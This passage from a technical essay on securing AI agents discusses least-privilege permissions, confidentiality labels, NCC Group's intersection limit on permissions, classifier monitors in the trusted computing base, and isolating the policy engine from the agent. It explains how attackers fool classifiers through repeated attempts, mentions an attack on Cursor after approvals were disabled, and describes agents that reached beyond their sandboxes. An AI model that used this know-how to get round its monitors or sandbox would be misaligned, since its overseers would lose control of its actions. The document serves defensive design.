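AgentBound leaves the final choice of permissions to people, which matters because its general permissions restrict popular servers very little. Of the 296 servers, 83% needed to make network connections, 80% to read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and 74% to read files. A server with all three permissions could steal data. The protection comes from approving only a specific folder, password and address. One maintainer rejected a blanket permission to read environment variables for this reason.

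People approve requests they do not understand, especially when a program asks often. An attack on the code editor Cursor worked only after a developer had turned off some or all of its approval requests. Sharma and Shah propose that the system deny any request it cannot interpret clearly. This is safe, but frequent denials give users a reason to grant broad permissions in advance.

Labels can cause the same problem. If everything the model writes takes the highest label of anything it has read, reading one confidential document makes all its later output confidential. Suppose 5% of a company's documents are confidential, and an agent reads 20 of them at random for each report. About 64% of the reports would be labeled confidential, even if most contained no secrets. Users would either stop sharing reports or learn to approve every exception.

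The agent could use a separate session for each task, so that labels from one task don't carry over to the next. It could also have a model with no tools extract a few fields from each document, as CaMeL does. A rule could then give a delivery date a lower label than the contract it came from. Someone has to decide that the date is safe to release, and the code that applies that decision becomes part of the TCB.

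NCC Group suggests a simple upper limit on permissions. If *R*ᵢ is the set of things that the author of input *i* may do, the model should be able to do at most

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

Under NCC Group's limit, a model that has read a stranger's product review can then do no more than the stranger could. The limit also applies to any other model that reads the first model's output. Trinity's example policy is weaker because it depends only on the most recent input. After the user sent another message, the policy would no longer apply, even though an attacker's text could still be in the model's context. NCC Group's limit would still apply, but it would also prevent an agent that had read one incoming email from changing Maya's calendar unless she confirmed the change.

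### AI classifiers in the TCB

Rules written in code cannot easily recognise a harmful message or a sensitive paragraph, so some designs use another AI model to judge each action. Such a classifier may notice, for example, that an email to a permitted recipient contains a suspicious bank account number.

Sharma and Shah place classifiers outside the TCB but let the policy depend on the classifiers' results. They say enforcement is still deterministic because the engine always treats the same classification the same way. But by the definition used for hardware and kernels, the classifier is in the TCB for confidentiality, because if it wrongly marks a file public, the engine can send that file and violate confidentiality.

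*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to such classifiers because nobody can state exactly what they will allow, or therefore prove that they enforce a policy. The classifiers also read text that an attacker may have written, and researchers have found attacks that fool both a model and the classifier guarding it.

Suppose a classifier stops 95% of attacks, and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. An attacker who makes 50 attempts gets past it with probability

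1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Attempts are not independent in practice. Some attacks will fail every time, but an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 50 attempts. A flaw in an ordinary policy engine can also let every attempt through, so deterministic code is not automatically safer. But engineers can examine a small engine and fix its flaws permanently.

How much harm a classifier can do depends on whether it can grant access or only refuse it. Suppose the policy engine allows an action only if

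rules(*a*) = allow and classifier(*a*) = allow

If an action needs approval from both the classifier and the rules, an attacker who fools the classifier gains only what the rules already allow. The classifier could still block every action, so it remains in the trusted computing base (TCB) for availability. If either approval were enough, the classifier could override every rule, and an attacker would only have to get past the easier of the two. Claude Code now combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox, but the protection depends on how the user sets them up.

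A language model can also help write rules without judging live requests. AgentBound uses one to draft manifests, but a developer can review the draft before anyone relies on it, and documents an attacker supplies later cannot change it.

### Separate code with the same privileges

Moving the policy engine out of the main agent program does not improve security if both still run with the same rights. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as an example. The toolkit is a separate package that checks an agent's actions, but it runs in the same process as the agent. Malicious code in that process could change the engine's memory or bypass the engine when calling a tool. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-level governance and does not claim that it isolates agents as a kernel would.

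Pirch and colleagues found a similar problem in four agents with very different designs: OpenClaw, a version built for security, one built to be small, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. All four checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, and all four put trusted and untrusted text in the same model context. They note that small size alone does not provide isolation.

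MCP servers are separate programs, often written by different developers, and page tables already keep their memory apart. But a server that runs under the user's account can usually still read the user's files and settings, including the agent's. AgentBound removes those rights.

A better arrangement would run the policy engine under a different account or in a different virtual machine from the agent, and give the engine the only copy of the credentials. The agent would have no network connection except to the engine. Malicious code in the agent could then send bad requests but could not avoid the engine's check. Each tool would also run separately, because a tool with the mail credential does not need the database credential.

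The sandbox needs limits on both files and network access. If an agent can read every file, it may be able to leak them through a single permitted address. If it can change system files, it may be able to remove the network limits. When working out what each agent can reach, an operator also has to include any service that several sandboxes can use, such as a package store or a log server. In July 2026, a service shared by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents gave them much wider reach than intended, including into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

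AgentKernel proposes checking both an agent's stated intention and the system calls that its tools actually make. For example, a tool with permission to convert a document might start another program that opens a network connection. The policy engine receives only the request to convert the document, while a check in the operating system can detect the connection. Linking the two checks would expose this mismatch, but it would also put more privileged code in the kernel.

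No single party can put all these limits in place, so the duties have to be divided:

| Party | Duties for least privilege |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Tie permissions to the current task instead of to the agent permanently, check access before each tool runs, and limit how often the agent can call tools |
| Organisation that deploys the agent | Adjust the permissions to its own setting, require fresh approval for anything outside them, and avoid giving the agent broad rights on the host |
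| Cloud platform | Provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access |

Whoever controls the finished product should enforce the isolation. If a company sells the agent as a hosted service, that is the developer. If a customer installs open-source software on a rented machine, it is the customer and the cloud platform. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has no cloud platform to help, so they have to create a separate account or virtual machine themselves and decide which passwords to put in it.
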